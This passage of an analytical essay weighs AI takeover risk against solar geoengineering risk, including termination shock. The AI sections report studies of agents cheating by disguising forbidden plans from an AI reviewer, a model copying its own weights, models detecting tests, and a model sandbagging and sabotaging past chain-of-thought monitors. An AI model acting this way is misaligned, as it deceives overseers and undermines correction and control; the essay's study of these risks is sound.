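In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested that hope in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small language model, and tested them. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores but not the test questions, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's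 general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for the same benchmarks. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

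This comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is partly luck, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. The difference in cost is still striking, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

They also had one AI model try to align a more capable one, which is closer to the real problem. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on the best dataset, which had around 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

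The agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer, another AI model, by disguising it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report for any failure came from cheating.

All this worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues had argued three months earlier that the most important parts of alignment research lack such measures. People most need to know how a very capable system would behave if it had a real opportunity to do serious harm, but nobody can safely give it one. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results prove. Human judgement is unreliable here. An AI trained to do research that wins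 human approval would still make errors, and they would tend to be the ones that human reviewers are worst at spotting.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about adding up evidence with shared weaknesses. Suppose a company runs five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous system one time in five. If the tests fail independently, all five miss it only once in about 3,000 cases (0.2 to the fifth power). If they share a blind spot, all five miss it one time in five. A company that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous system by a factor of 625, even if every result was correct. Agents built from the same model, with the same training data, are especially likely to share blind spots.

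Less frequent misbehaviour also doesn't necessarily mean less risk. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, the company called Claude Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model misbehaved less often, but it could do more damage when it did.

There is good evidence that nobody can yet align AI reliably. Whether somebody will learn how before superintelligence arrives depends on how quickly both alignment research and AI development progress, and the results of 2026 can support either answer.

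### Whether it would seek power, and could get it

In 2002, Nick Bostrom warned that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that led it to annihilate humanity. Bostrom argues that its intelligence would not necessarily prevent this, because intelligence and final goals can vary independently, a claim now known as the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence helps a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, and a superintelligent system could understand human morality without acting on it.

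A second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why so many different goals might lead to conflict. An instrumental goal is a means to another goal, as money is for most people. Staying in operation and acquiring resources would help with almost any final goal. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material for paperclips. Kasirzadeh recounts a similar story, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove a mathematical conjecture. Neither machine needs to be hostile to people or to have feelings.

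Solar geoengineering has no counterpart to this premise, because particles in the stratosphere have no aims and do not stop people from changing their minds.

The thesis is weaker than the thought experiments suggest, because they assume a system whose only goal has no natural end. A system whose only goal is to translate a letter gains very little from controlling the electricity grid, and nothing once the translation is finished. But companies want to sell systems that can run long projects with little supervision, and money, access and continued operation are useful for those projects.

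Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training language models with human feedback. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training methods produce systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Such a system would gain a great deal from controlling whatever assigns the scores.

So far, self-preservation has appeared only in simple forms and under artificial conditions. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Outside the laboratory, such a model would have needed somewhere to run the copy, but the models that Bengio and colleagues reviewed could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

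A system also needs the means to take power, and its reliance on people for physical work is an obstacle. Software cannot mine copper or repair a power station. A superintelligent system would depend on data centres and on a supply chain of many thousands of firms, all staffed by people. If it killed those people too early, it would soon lose its electricity. Robots might eventually replace them, but someone would first have to build the robots, and the factories to make them would take years to set up.

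Those who accept the premise reply that a system could use people long before it could replace them. It could pay, persuade or deceive them, as human leaders do, and few would need to know what they were helping with. Christiano lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as areas where AI could have an advantage over humanity. OpenAI's account of Astra suggests that the hacking, at least, is no longer hypothetical.

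People may also hand over much of the access themselves. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system's surroundings matter as much as its abilities: how critical its work is, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A system with access to cloud computers has many more opportunities to escape control than a customer service chatbot. Competition pushes companies to grant wider access and spend less on safeguards that slow them down.

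Physical bottlenecks could therefore delay a takeover by years without preventing it. During that time, people could still cut off the AI's power if they knew they had a reason to.

### Whether humans could correct it in time

Early AI systems that misbehave are likely to do it clumsily. Every case of cheating or deception described above is public because somebody caught it. The models that Bengio and colleagues reviewed usually failed at something basic when they behaved in these ways, or researchers detected them. On this view, developers will see many small failures before a large one, and will fix or switch off the systems responsible. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), LeCun considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. In the same programme, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, said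 that building it with current methods would go catastrophically wrong.

A capable system with the wrong aims could hide the warning signs that the optimistic view relies on. It would have good reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, and until then it would look exactly like a well-aligned system. To do this, it would have to recognise when it is being tested, which models now do regularly. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI lists this awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests.

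It would also have to hide its reasoning. Leading models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

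These tests measured what Astra could do when told to. They did not find that it tends to hide things in ordinary use, and it broke safety restrictions less often there than its predecessor did. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages in the notes, and thinks the problem may largely affect tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, the newsletter Transformer quoted Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, saying this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

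Other grounds for reassurance could weaken in the same way. Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not have undermined its own safety assessment rested partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, a limitation that companies are working hard to remove.

Scientists normally correct mistakes by trying things and seeing what goes wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Experiments and Einstein's special theory of relativity eventually led physicists to abandon the idea, and the mistake had done little harm. With a very capable AI system, people might not discover that their safety assessment was wrong until after they had deployed the system.

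The risk depends greatly on how much capability increases from one generation of AI systems to the next. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the first system to attempt serious harm will probably fail, and people will learn from the attempt. If an intelligence explosion compresses many generations into a few months, people may not get that chance to learn. Early detection would also be of limited use if people willingly gave up control by relying on AI for more and more decisions.

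Christiano was once one of the better-known believers in a gradual and manageable transition. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In lectures that autumn, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could. He added that no such number is based on a quantitative model or a comparable class of events. His change of mind is worth taking seriously because recent evidence moved him away from a position he had held for years. But the fourth premise, that an AI system could hold out against a determined effort to shut it down, is still a prediction, because nobody has yet seen one do so.

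### Deliberate misuse

People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose. The AI would only have to give an attacker a dangerous new ability; it would not have to be misaligned or superintelligent. Aligning an AI with its user's intentions would make matters worse if the user intended mass murder, so developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests.

The attacker could be a government or a company as well as a terrorist. LeCun thinks the greatest danger from AI is that a few people will capture control of it, because everyone else will get their information through it. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since somebody might deliberately direct an AI system to escape human control.

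Most research on catastrophic misuse concerns biological weapons. Language models do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through their own testing that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks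 that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The other results, however, slightly favor the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis that was not part of the original plan, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no effect.

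So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On the main question, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about newer models, or about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills these participants lacked.

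## How reflecting sunlight cools the planet, and what could go wrong while it runs

A solar geoengineering programme could do harm even if it worked as intended. The particles that cool the planet also change where rain falls, dim the light that reaches crops and help destroy ozone. Whether these effects could cause a global catastrophe depends mostly on how much warming the programme offsets.

### From sulphur gas to a cooler surface

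Sunlight supplies an average of about 340 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere. Reflecting an extra 1% would remove 3.4 watts per square metre, roughly the heat that greenhouse gases added since 1850 now trap.

In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would carry a sulphur gas about 20 kilometres up, into the dry, stable layer above the weather. Parson and Keith (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering*, explain that sulphur dioxide, the gas most studies assume, would oxidise over about a month and then combine with water to form droplets of sulphuric acid. The droplets are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, close to the wavelength of visible light, so they scatter sunlight well and send some of it back to space. Heat from the ground has a much longer wavelength, so most of it passes through.

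People already cool the planet this way by accident. Burning fossil fuels puts sulphur particles into the lower atmosphere. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that these particles may offset about 0.5°C of warming, although estimates vary widely. They also do immense damage to health and fall out of the air within days. Particles in the stratosphere last about 100 times as long, so the same cooling needs about a hundredth of the sulphur.

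The particles still fall eventually. Estimates of how long they stay up on average range from about a year to more than a year and a half, depending partly on height. If a programme injects 10 million tonnes a year and each tonne stays up for a year on average, the amount overhead settles at 10 million tonnes, with new particles replacing those that fall. If the injections stop, about half is gone after eight months and about seven-eighths after two years. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the operators would have to keep injecting for as long as they wanted the cooling. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) warns that this could mean many decades or even centuries, and that nobody would know at the start how long.

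### What one eruption can and cannot show

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight. It released about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, containing about 8.5 million tonnes of sulphur, which formed droplets in the atmosphere. The average temperature at the Earth's surface dropped by up to 0.5°C, then mostly recovered over the next couple of years as the droplets fell out.

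The Pinatubo eruption is good evidence that the mechanism works and that a single injection of this size does not cause a worldwide disaster. It is weaker evidence about the effects of decades of injection. A volcano puts sulphur into fairly clean air, but a continuing programme would release fresh gas among existing droplets. Some of the new sulphur would condense on those droplets and make them bigger. Bigger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall sooner, so doubling the injections would less than double the cooling.

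Two years is also too short for the oceans to cool fully. A lasting layer as thick as Pinatubo's would cool the surface by more than half a degree and allow time for changes in ocean currents, ice and ecosystems that are too slow to appear after a brief eruption.

### Tonnes and dollars per degree

The simulated programme described earlier injected 8 million tonnes of sulphur a year, equivalent to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) describes this as enough to offset roughly a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. By this rough estimate, each degree of cooling would take a little over 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year.

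Parson and Keith put the cost of delivery to 20 kilometres at a few thousand dollars a tonne. At $3,000, one degree would cost

5.3 million × $3,000 ≈ $16 billion a year.

Researchers disagree by a factor of two on some basic aerosol physics, so the programme could easily need 10 million tonnes and cost $32 billion. Even $32 billion is only around 2% of what the world spends on clean energy, though it excludes monitoring and any compensation for people the programme harms.

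The money would also have to cover new aircraft, because existing planes that fly above 20 kilometres can carry only a few tonnes each. Parson and Keith are confident that manufacturers could build suitable aircraft with existing engine and airframe technology. They are much less confident about other ways to reflect sunlight, such as spraying sea salt into clouds, because no sprayer yet comes close to the required output.

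### Direct harm

Tang and Kemp identify four ways stratospheric aerosol injection could contribute to global catastrophic risk. It could cause a catastrophe directly, interact with another hazard such as nuclear war, put stress on connected systems such as food and politics, or create latent risk, chiefly termination shock if the injections stopped. They reviewed existing research for plausible routes to disaster and did not try to estimate their probabilities.

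Changes in rainfall are probably the most serious of the known direct effects. Sunlight supplies the energy that evaporates water, so reflecting it tends to reduce rain. *A temporary, moderate and responsive scenario for solar geoengineering* (Keith and MacMartin, 2015) says that a programme that cancelled all the warming from carbon dioxide would reduce rainfall in most places. But stopping the rise in rainfall takes less reflection than stopping the rise in temperature, so a smaller programme could keep average rainfall near its old level while leaving some of the warming.

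Local rainfall matters more to a farmer than the average. Parson and Keith summarise simulations that assume moderate greenhouse gas emissions, offset half the warming or less, and cool both hemispheres equally. In these, average and extreme temperature and rainfall moved further from their pre-industrial state on less than 0.5% of the Earth's surface, and water availability did so on less than 2%. Half a percent of the Earth's surface is still about 2.5 million square kilometres, nearly the size of Argentina, although some of that would be sea.

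Other assumptions give worse results. In one high-emissions study that Tang and Kemp cite, masking 5°C of warming left many regions with too much or too little rain in some seasons. Tang and Kemp also expect large programmes to weaken monsoon rains. If operators cooled one hemisphere much more than the other, the tropical rain belt would shift towards the warmer one. The Royal Society has good confidence that global rainfall would fall, but little in forecasts for particular regions, partly because researchers have run these simulations on relatively few climate models.

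The droplets also deplete ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light, by speeding up reactions that turn chlorine into ozone-destroying forms. Parson and Keith expect even a partial, balanced programme to deplete some ozone and add to air pollution lower in the atmosphere. They cite research that estimated such a programme would prevent about 100 times as many deaths from heat as it would cause through pollution and ultraviolet light.

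Even if that ratio were wrong by a factor of ten, the programme would still save far more people than it killed in these ways. But Tang and Kemp consider such estimates very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out deaths from failed harvests and conflict. A badly chosen particle could also destroy much more ozone. Solid particles such as calcite might do less damage than sulphuric acid, but they might clump together when aircraft release them.

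Ocean acidification would almost certainly continue under a programme of any size. Seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, and reflecting sunlight does not remove carbon dioxide from the air. The programme would make acidification worse mainly if the cooling led governments to cut emissions more slowly.

Overcooling could affect some regions or the whole planet. Injecting along the equator is the most efficient way to lower the global average temperature, but it would cool the tropics too much and the poles too little. Operators could correct this by injecting at several latitudes. Cooling the whole planet too far would take a larger mistake, or several countries injecting without coordination. Tang and Kemp's evidence for that possibility comes from early work in game theory, which does not establish how likely it is or how cold the planet would get.

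Tang and Kemp conclude that none of these effects seems remotely capable of causing a global catastrophe, particularly if the programme is limited, but they can't rule out an unforeseen climate tipping point.

How reassuring this is depends on how hard people have looked for problems. Parson and Keith cite an estimate that funders spent only $95 million on solar geoengineering research between 2008 and 2021. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office (POST), puts the total for 2007 to 2025 at around $340 million. But much of the relevant science is older and was done for other purposes. Scientists have published more than 2,500 papers on stratospheric aerosols since 1961. Many climate scientists also dislike geoengineering enough to have looked eagerly for flaws.

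Most of that effort has gone into studying fairly careful programmes. Tang and Kemp complain that researchers tend to model cases such as halving the warming or injecting particles only in spring, and rarely model several countries using different particles to reach different temperatures. The lack of a known route to catastrophe is therefore decent evidence that a small, careful programme would not cause one, but much weaker evidence that a large, careless programme would not.

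### Harm in combination with another disaster

Tang and Kemp think geoengineering is unlikely to set off another global catastrophe, unless it provokes a war between great powers. They are more worried that it would make an existing catastrophe worse.

The mildest case Tang and Kemp consider is a large volcanic eruption, whose direct contribution to catastrophic risk they rate as modest. The simulations described earlier suggest that the eruption's cooling would not simply add to the programme's, but the operators would still have to cut back injections within weeks. They might also have to inject more in the opposite hemisphere, to keep the two hemispheres at similar temperatures and avoid disturbing rainfall. Governments would need to agree on these changes quickly, possibly while the eruption was disrupting trade.

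In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years, and the reflective particles already in the atmosphere would add to the cold while they lasted. Nobody had modelled the two effects together when Tang and Kemp wrote in 2021, so it is unknown whether they would simply add up. If the war also destroyed the geoengineering programme, the cold could give way to rapid warming.

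A severe solar storm could knock out a programme's aircraft and satellites, and a pandemic might leave too few people or too little money to keep it going. In both cases most of the added danger would come from stopping the injections.

### Harvests, disease and disputes

Several small problems can cause a large failure when systems depend closely on one another. Tang and Kemp give the example of the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and caused losses of roughly $6–10 billion. They look for similar weak points in food, health and politics.

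Studies disagree about how geoengineering would affect crops. Plants can benefit from extra carbon dioxide and suffer from heat, so they might grow well in a cooler world with plenty of carbon dioxide. One study with carbon dioxide at 800 parts per million, nearly twice the present level, found higher global yields of maize, wheat and rice under geoengineering. Other studies found that reduced sunlight lowered groundnut yields in India or cancelled the benefit of cooler weather. Several of these studies assumed injection at the equator, which designers now try to avoid, so Tang and Kemp draw no firm conclusion about whether yields would rise or fall. They worry because a small drop in staple crops can cause a much larger rise in prices, and food prices have contributed to political violence.

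The health effects have been studied even less, and Tang and Kemp found only four papers on them. Weaker monsoons might increase cholera, and changes in temperature might move malaria into places where people have little immunity. Tang and Kemp call the likely effects modest but not negligible.

Disputes over droughts could begin even if the programme had not caused any. Suppose a region normally has a severe drought one year in ten, or an average of two in 20 years. If it has four in the first 20 years of a programme, many farmers will blame it, but chance alone would produce four or more about 13% of the time. The Royal Society warns that it might take decades to detect even the effect on surface temperatures with confidence, and regional weather varies more from year to year than the global average does. Climate models could help to assign blame, but a government that distrusted the programme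 would have good reason to question their regional results.

The suspicion would have a precedent, because the American military seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt North Vietnamese supply lines. Tang and Kemp think stratospheric injection would make a poor weapon because nobody could aim it precisely, but a country years into a drought may not be convinced. Mathur (2026), in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*, reports a €35 million European Union tender for research on how governments could detect an intervention, trace its source and assess its effects.

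Tang and Kemp find that these stresses on food, health and politics look modest at present, but they cannot rule out that several together might start a wider collapse. This finding is less certain than the one about direct effects, because nothing constrains how governments would respond to a failed harvest thirty years from now as tightly as physics and chemistry constrain what droplets can do to ozone.

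### The dispute over "showstoppers"

In all these cases, Tang and Kemp treat the amount of warming masked, which they call the programme's "thickness", as especially important. A thicker programme has stronger side effects, and more warming returns if it fails. They expect a small, well-coordinated programme to carry negligible risk but see many potential dangers in a large, uncoordinated one. They therefore see little use in asking whether stratospheric aerosol injection is a global catastrophic risk without specifying how much would be used and under what political conditions.

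This helps to explain a recent public disagreement. On 21 September 2026 David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago and co-author of two of the works above, told a panel in New York that 25 years of research had found few significant new risks and "no showstoppers". He limited this claim to "hemispherically balanced, relatively small amounts of sunlight reflection", according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026), a news item from the organiser, Frontiers. He considers the harms of such a programme small compared with its benefits, but he also acknowledged legitimate concerns about governance.

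Four months earlier, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had published a working paper with the subtitle "Scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution". SRM, or solar radiation modification, is another name for solar geoengineering. De Richter (2026) copied the paper's summary of findings to a geoengineering mailing list in a post titled *UNEP*. In that summary, UNEP said the feasibility, effectiveness and safety of the main methods were deeply uncertain. It also said existing modelling relied heavily on idealised assumptions and was "poorly equipped to predict real-world outcomes", but it supported limited research under international oversight.

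The subtitle goes further than those findings. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, the Ghanaian climate scientist Kwesi Quagraine points out that having too little evidence to justify deployment is different from having evidence that the method isn't viable. He argues that the major scientific assessments support only the first claim. Janos Pasztor, who formerly led a geoengineering governance initiative, adds that viability is partly a political judgement. UNEP's first page also objects that the method does not address the root cause of climate change. That is true, but Josh Horton, also of the University of Chicago, replies that the same test would rule out adaptation, which UNEP supports.

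Some campaigners think UNEP was too lenient. Mary Church, who leads a campaign against geoengineering, argues in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (Church, 2026) that nobody can test the effects of solar geoengineering without using it on a large scale for a long time. She also argues that UNEP's own findings should have led it to oppose further development.

Keith and UNEP mostly agree on the basic physics. Keith accepts that any such intervention does some harm, and he and Parson warn in their review that unbalanced cooling would severely disrupt the climate. But Keith and UNEP disagree about how far to trust the models. Keith thinks a trusted assessment of existing science is needed much more than new science, whereas UNEP considers regional effects and the response of ecosystems poorly understood. In its briefing, the Royal Society finds robust evidence for the global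 effect, which supports Keith, but agrees with UNEP about the regional effects.

Their larger disagreement is about how people would use the technology. Keith's claim is well supported for the programme he describes, but UNEP is also concerned with uneven effects, abrupt endings and commitments lasting several generations. Tang and Kemp agree with Keith that restrained and coordinated use would most likely be benign. But they think governments are most likely to turn to geoengineering in a world of extreme warming and political fragmentation. Governments would then want a lot of cooling and find it hard to agree on how to produce it, and Keith's claim does not cover a programme run under those conditions.

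## What happens if the cooling stops suddenly

If a solar geoengineering programme that masked a lot of warming stopped suddenly, much of that warming would arrive within years instead of decades. Tang and Kemp think stratospheric injection contributes most to global catastrophic risk through this termination shock, because it could worsen other disasters. The basic physics is fairly well settled, but researchers disagree about whether anyone would let a termination shock happen.

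### How the warming comes back

If all the injection aircraft suddenly stop flying, the particles already in the stratosphere continue to reflect sunlight as they drift down. Fewer remain each month, so they reflect less sunlight and offset less of the warming from greenhouse gases. The temperature climbs towards the level it would have reached without the programme.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, calculate that 98% of the particles would remain after a week and 92% after a month. The surface then warms slowly because the oceans absorb heat. In model experiments they cite, a sudden change in the planet's energy balance produced about a quarter of its eventual warming within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century.

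By that measure, ending a programme that masked 2°C would add about 1°C in the first decade. In other simulations, the warming returns faster. *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies suggest the masked warming would return in five to eight years.

| Masked warming | Rise in the first decade, if half returns | Average rise per year, if all returns in 5–8 years |
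|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 0.25°C | 0.06–0.10°C |
| 2°C | 1°C | 0.25–0.40°C |

The two estimates probably differ partly because they measure different things. The slower one includes warming that appears only after the deep ocean has adjusted, which takes centuries. The faster one measures how long the temperature takes to return to the path it would have followed without the cooling.

For comparison, the decade to 2016 was about 0.1°C warmer than the decade before, which Parker and Irvine call slow by recent standards. Warming peaks at about 0.2°C a decade in a scenario with deep emission cuts, and at about 0.5°C a decade in one with very high emissions. Ending the 2°C programme would warm the planet at least twice as fast as the high-emissions scenario, and perhaps eight times as fast. Ending the 0.5°C programme would add 0.25°C in a decade on the slow estimate, a little more than the peak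 rate with deep cuts. In both cases, new emissions would add further warming.

Parker and Irvine suggest that the danger becomes significant once a programme masks a few tenths of a degree. If people will accept at most 0.2°C of extra warming a decade, and half the masked warming returns in a decade, operators could switch off a programme masking up to 0.4°C all at once. They could safely phase out a larger one at 0.2°C a decade, which would take 50 years for each degree, or a century for the 2°C programme. Solar geoengineering could therefore be stopped after it had begun. A termination shock requires a large amount of cooling to end suddenly and stay off for many months.

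Most simulations of termination model an extreme case in which geoengineering prevents all further warming while emissions stay very high, then stops instantly and permanently. This gives the clearest signal and shows how large a shock could be, without estimating its likelihood. A short interruption has a much smaller effect. SRM360's *Termination shock*, a graphic based on simulations published in 2024, compares a one-year gap with a permanent stop and notes that restarting within a few months could avoid the rapid warming. *Impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection geoengineering deployment and termination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond the global average, using several climate models to follow extremes of temperature and rainfall over China up to 2100.

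Fast warming is hard on wildlife because many species have to move to stay in a climate that suits them. *Speed of environmental change frames relative ecological risk* uses a measure called climate velocity, the speed and direction an organism must move to stay at the same temperature. If it gets 1°C cooler for every 150 kilometres towards the pole, warming of 0.2°C a decade requires a move of 3 kilometres a year, and warming of 1°C a decade requires 15. Many birds could keep up with either rate, but a forest spreading by seed would struggle at the slower one and fall far behind at the faster one.

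SRM360's *What is termination shock* cites a study in which an abrupt stop forced species to move almost three times as fast, on average, as under moderate warming. It adds that rapid warming and changes in rainfall could affect food production in many regions. Failed harvests are the most plausible way for a termination shock to kill people on the scale of a global catastrophe, but none of these figures is an estimate of deaths.

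### Why people might restart in time

Parker and Irvine think people would have both the time and the motive to resume the cooling. Take the 2°C programme three months after it stops, when about 22% of the particles have gone. Even if all of those had vanished on the first day, and a quarter of the resulting warming had already appeared, the temperature would have risen by only

2°C × 0.22 × 0.25 ≈ 0.11°C.

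The same calculation for a full year gives about 0.3°C. Restarting would restore the layer only gradually. If operators stopped for eight months and then resumed at their old rate, they would need another eight months to make up half the loss, so they would probably inject extra for a while. Other methods allow less time. Sea salt sprayed into clouds lasts only days, so operators would have weeks rather than months to resume.

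Destroying the equipment would be difficult because a large programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, and attackers would have to disable most of them. But Parker and Irvine concede that a cyberattack could conceivably stop the whole system at once. Tang and Kemp give the example of a 2021 ransomware attack that shut down an American fuel pipeline. OpenAI's reports about Astra's hacking abilities have since added to this worry.

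Even a successful attack would not cause rapid warming if anyone kept spare aircraft to continue the cooling. Governments already duplicate systems they fear losing. The European Union, China and Russia each built their own satellite navigation system although they could use the American GPS.

A restart would also be cheap compared with the damage it prevented. Parker and Irvine assume $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run it, in line with the highest estimates for a very large programme. The combined output of the 20 largest economies would have to fall by over 90%, from about $62 trillion to $5 trillion, before $50 billion exceeded 1% of it. China or the United States could lose 70% of its output and still pay the bill alone with less than 1% of what was left. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%.

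Governments might also stop the cooling on purpose, perhaps because they blamed it for a drought. Parker and Irvine expect most opponents to prefer a slow phase-out, just as few people who object to a nuclear power station would want to close it by causing a meltdown. A government that did want an immediate stop could not end the cooling alone if many countries were able to run a programme, because it would have to impose the stop on all of them.

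Parker and Irvine acknowledge that the need for everyone's consent has a drawback, because a poor country could not stop the programme even if the programme ruined its harvests. *Efficacy assessment of Stratospheric Aerosol Scrubbing as a Counter Climate Intervention strategy*, by Jones, Haywood and colleagues, uses a climate model to examine whether opponents could counteract the particles. If they could, one determined country might be able to end the cooling without anyone else's agreement.

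### McKinnon's objection

In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon accepts that a delay between stopping and rapid warming is likely. But she disputes the claim that "relatively simple" policies would ensure a restart, which she thinks depends on governments behaving much better than they usually do.

She points out that states don't always do what they can afford to do. They could have afforded to cut emissions decades ago, and had overwhelming reasons to, but mostly didn't. Tang and Kemp make the same point about COVID-19 vaccines. One study valued three billion extra doses at $17.4 trillion and put their cost at $18–120 billion, yet production remained far too low.

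Spreading equipment across the world can also make a programme more fragile. McKinnon imagines one that depends on drones from China, nozzles from Russia, sulphur compounds from Iran and monitoring from Canada. If each country has a 1% chance of a serious disruption in a given year, the chance that at least one part fails is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

If each of the four instead runs a complete programme of its own, all four would fail in the same year only once in 100 million years (0.01⁴). That estimate assumes the failures are unrelated. A single cause that hit all four would make the spares nearly useless, just as extra AI safety tests add little if they all share a blind spot. Dispersal greatly reduces the risk in this design but increases it in the other.

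McKinnon argues that spare equipment could itself cause the cooling to stop suddenly. Whoever held the only working backup after a breakdown would control the world's temperature, so a state or company might sabotage the main programme to take over, and rivals might sabotage its backup in turn. The programme would be harder to guard than a power station, because its aircraft move about and its supply chain runs through many private firms. Somebody would also have to inspect the defences, which requires trust.

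She does not claim that the worst cases are the most likely. Following the philosopher Henry Shue, she argues that precise probabilities are unnecessary when the possible losses are massive, people understand how they would happen, and the conditions for them are building up. Planners should then start with the bad cases instead of assuming cooperation.

McKinnon's objection is strongest against a single programme shared among many countries. Parker and Irvine's argument doesn't depend on much trust if several powers own complete, independent systems, because one selfish government would be enough to restart the cooling. In their satellite navigation example, rivalry produced the spare capacity. McKinnon's saboteur also wants to control the cooling, and so has a reason to resume it. The danger would be a bungled takeover, or a conflict in which rivals destroyed one another's fleets.

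The argument for optimism therefore depends mainly on how many complete systems would exist and stay ready for decades. Parker and Irvine have the weaker case on this point. They admit that the incentive to prepare was also strong before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant. If the technology proved much costlier or harder than they assume, fewer countries could take over the cooling.

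Recent work gives some support to both sides. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the global temperature. That makes sabotage by a small actor less worrying, but if the reason is that few actors could run a programme, it also means fewer could step in to resume the cooling if it stopped. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) sees states and companies increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage. They might therefore build rival systems, as with satellite navigation, but this does not suggest that they would share one peacefully.

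### When another disaster ends the programme

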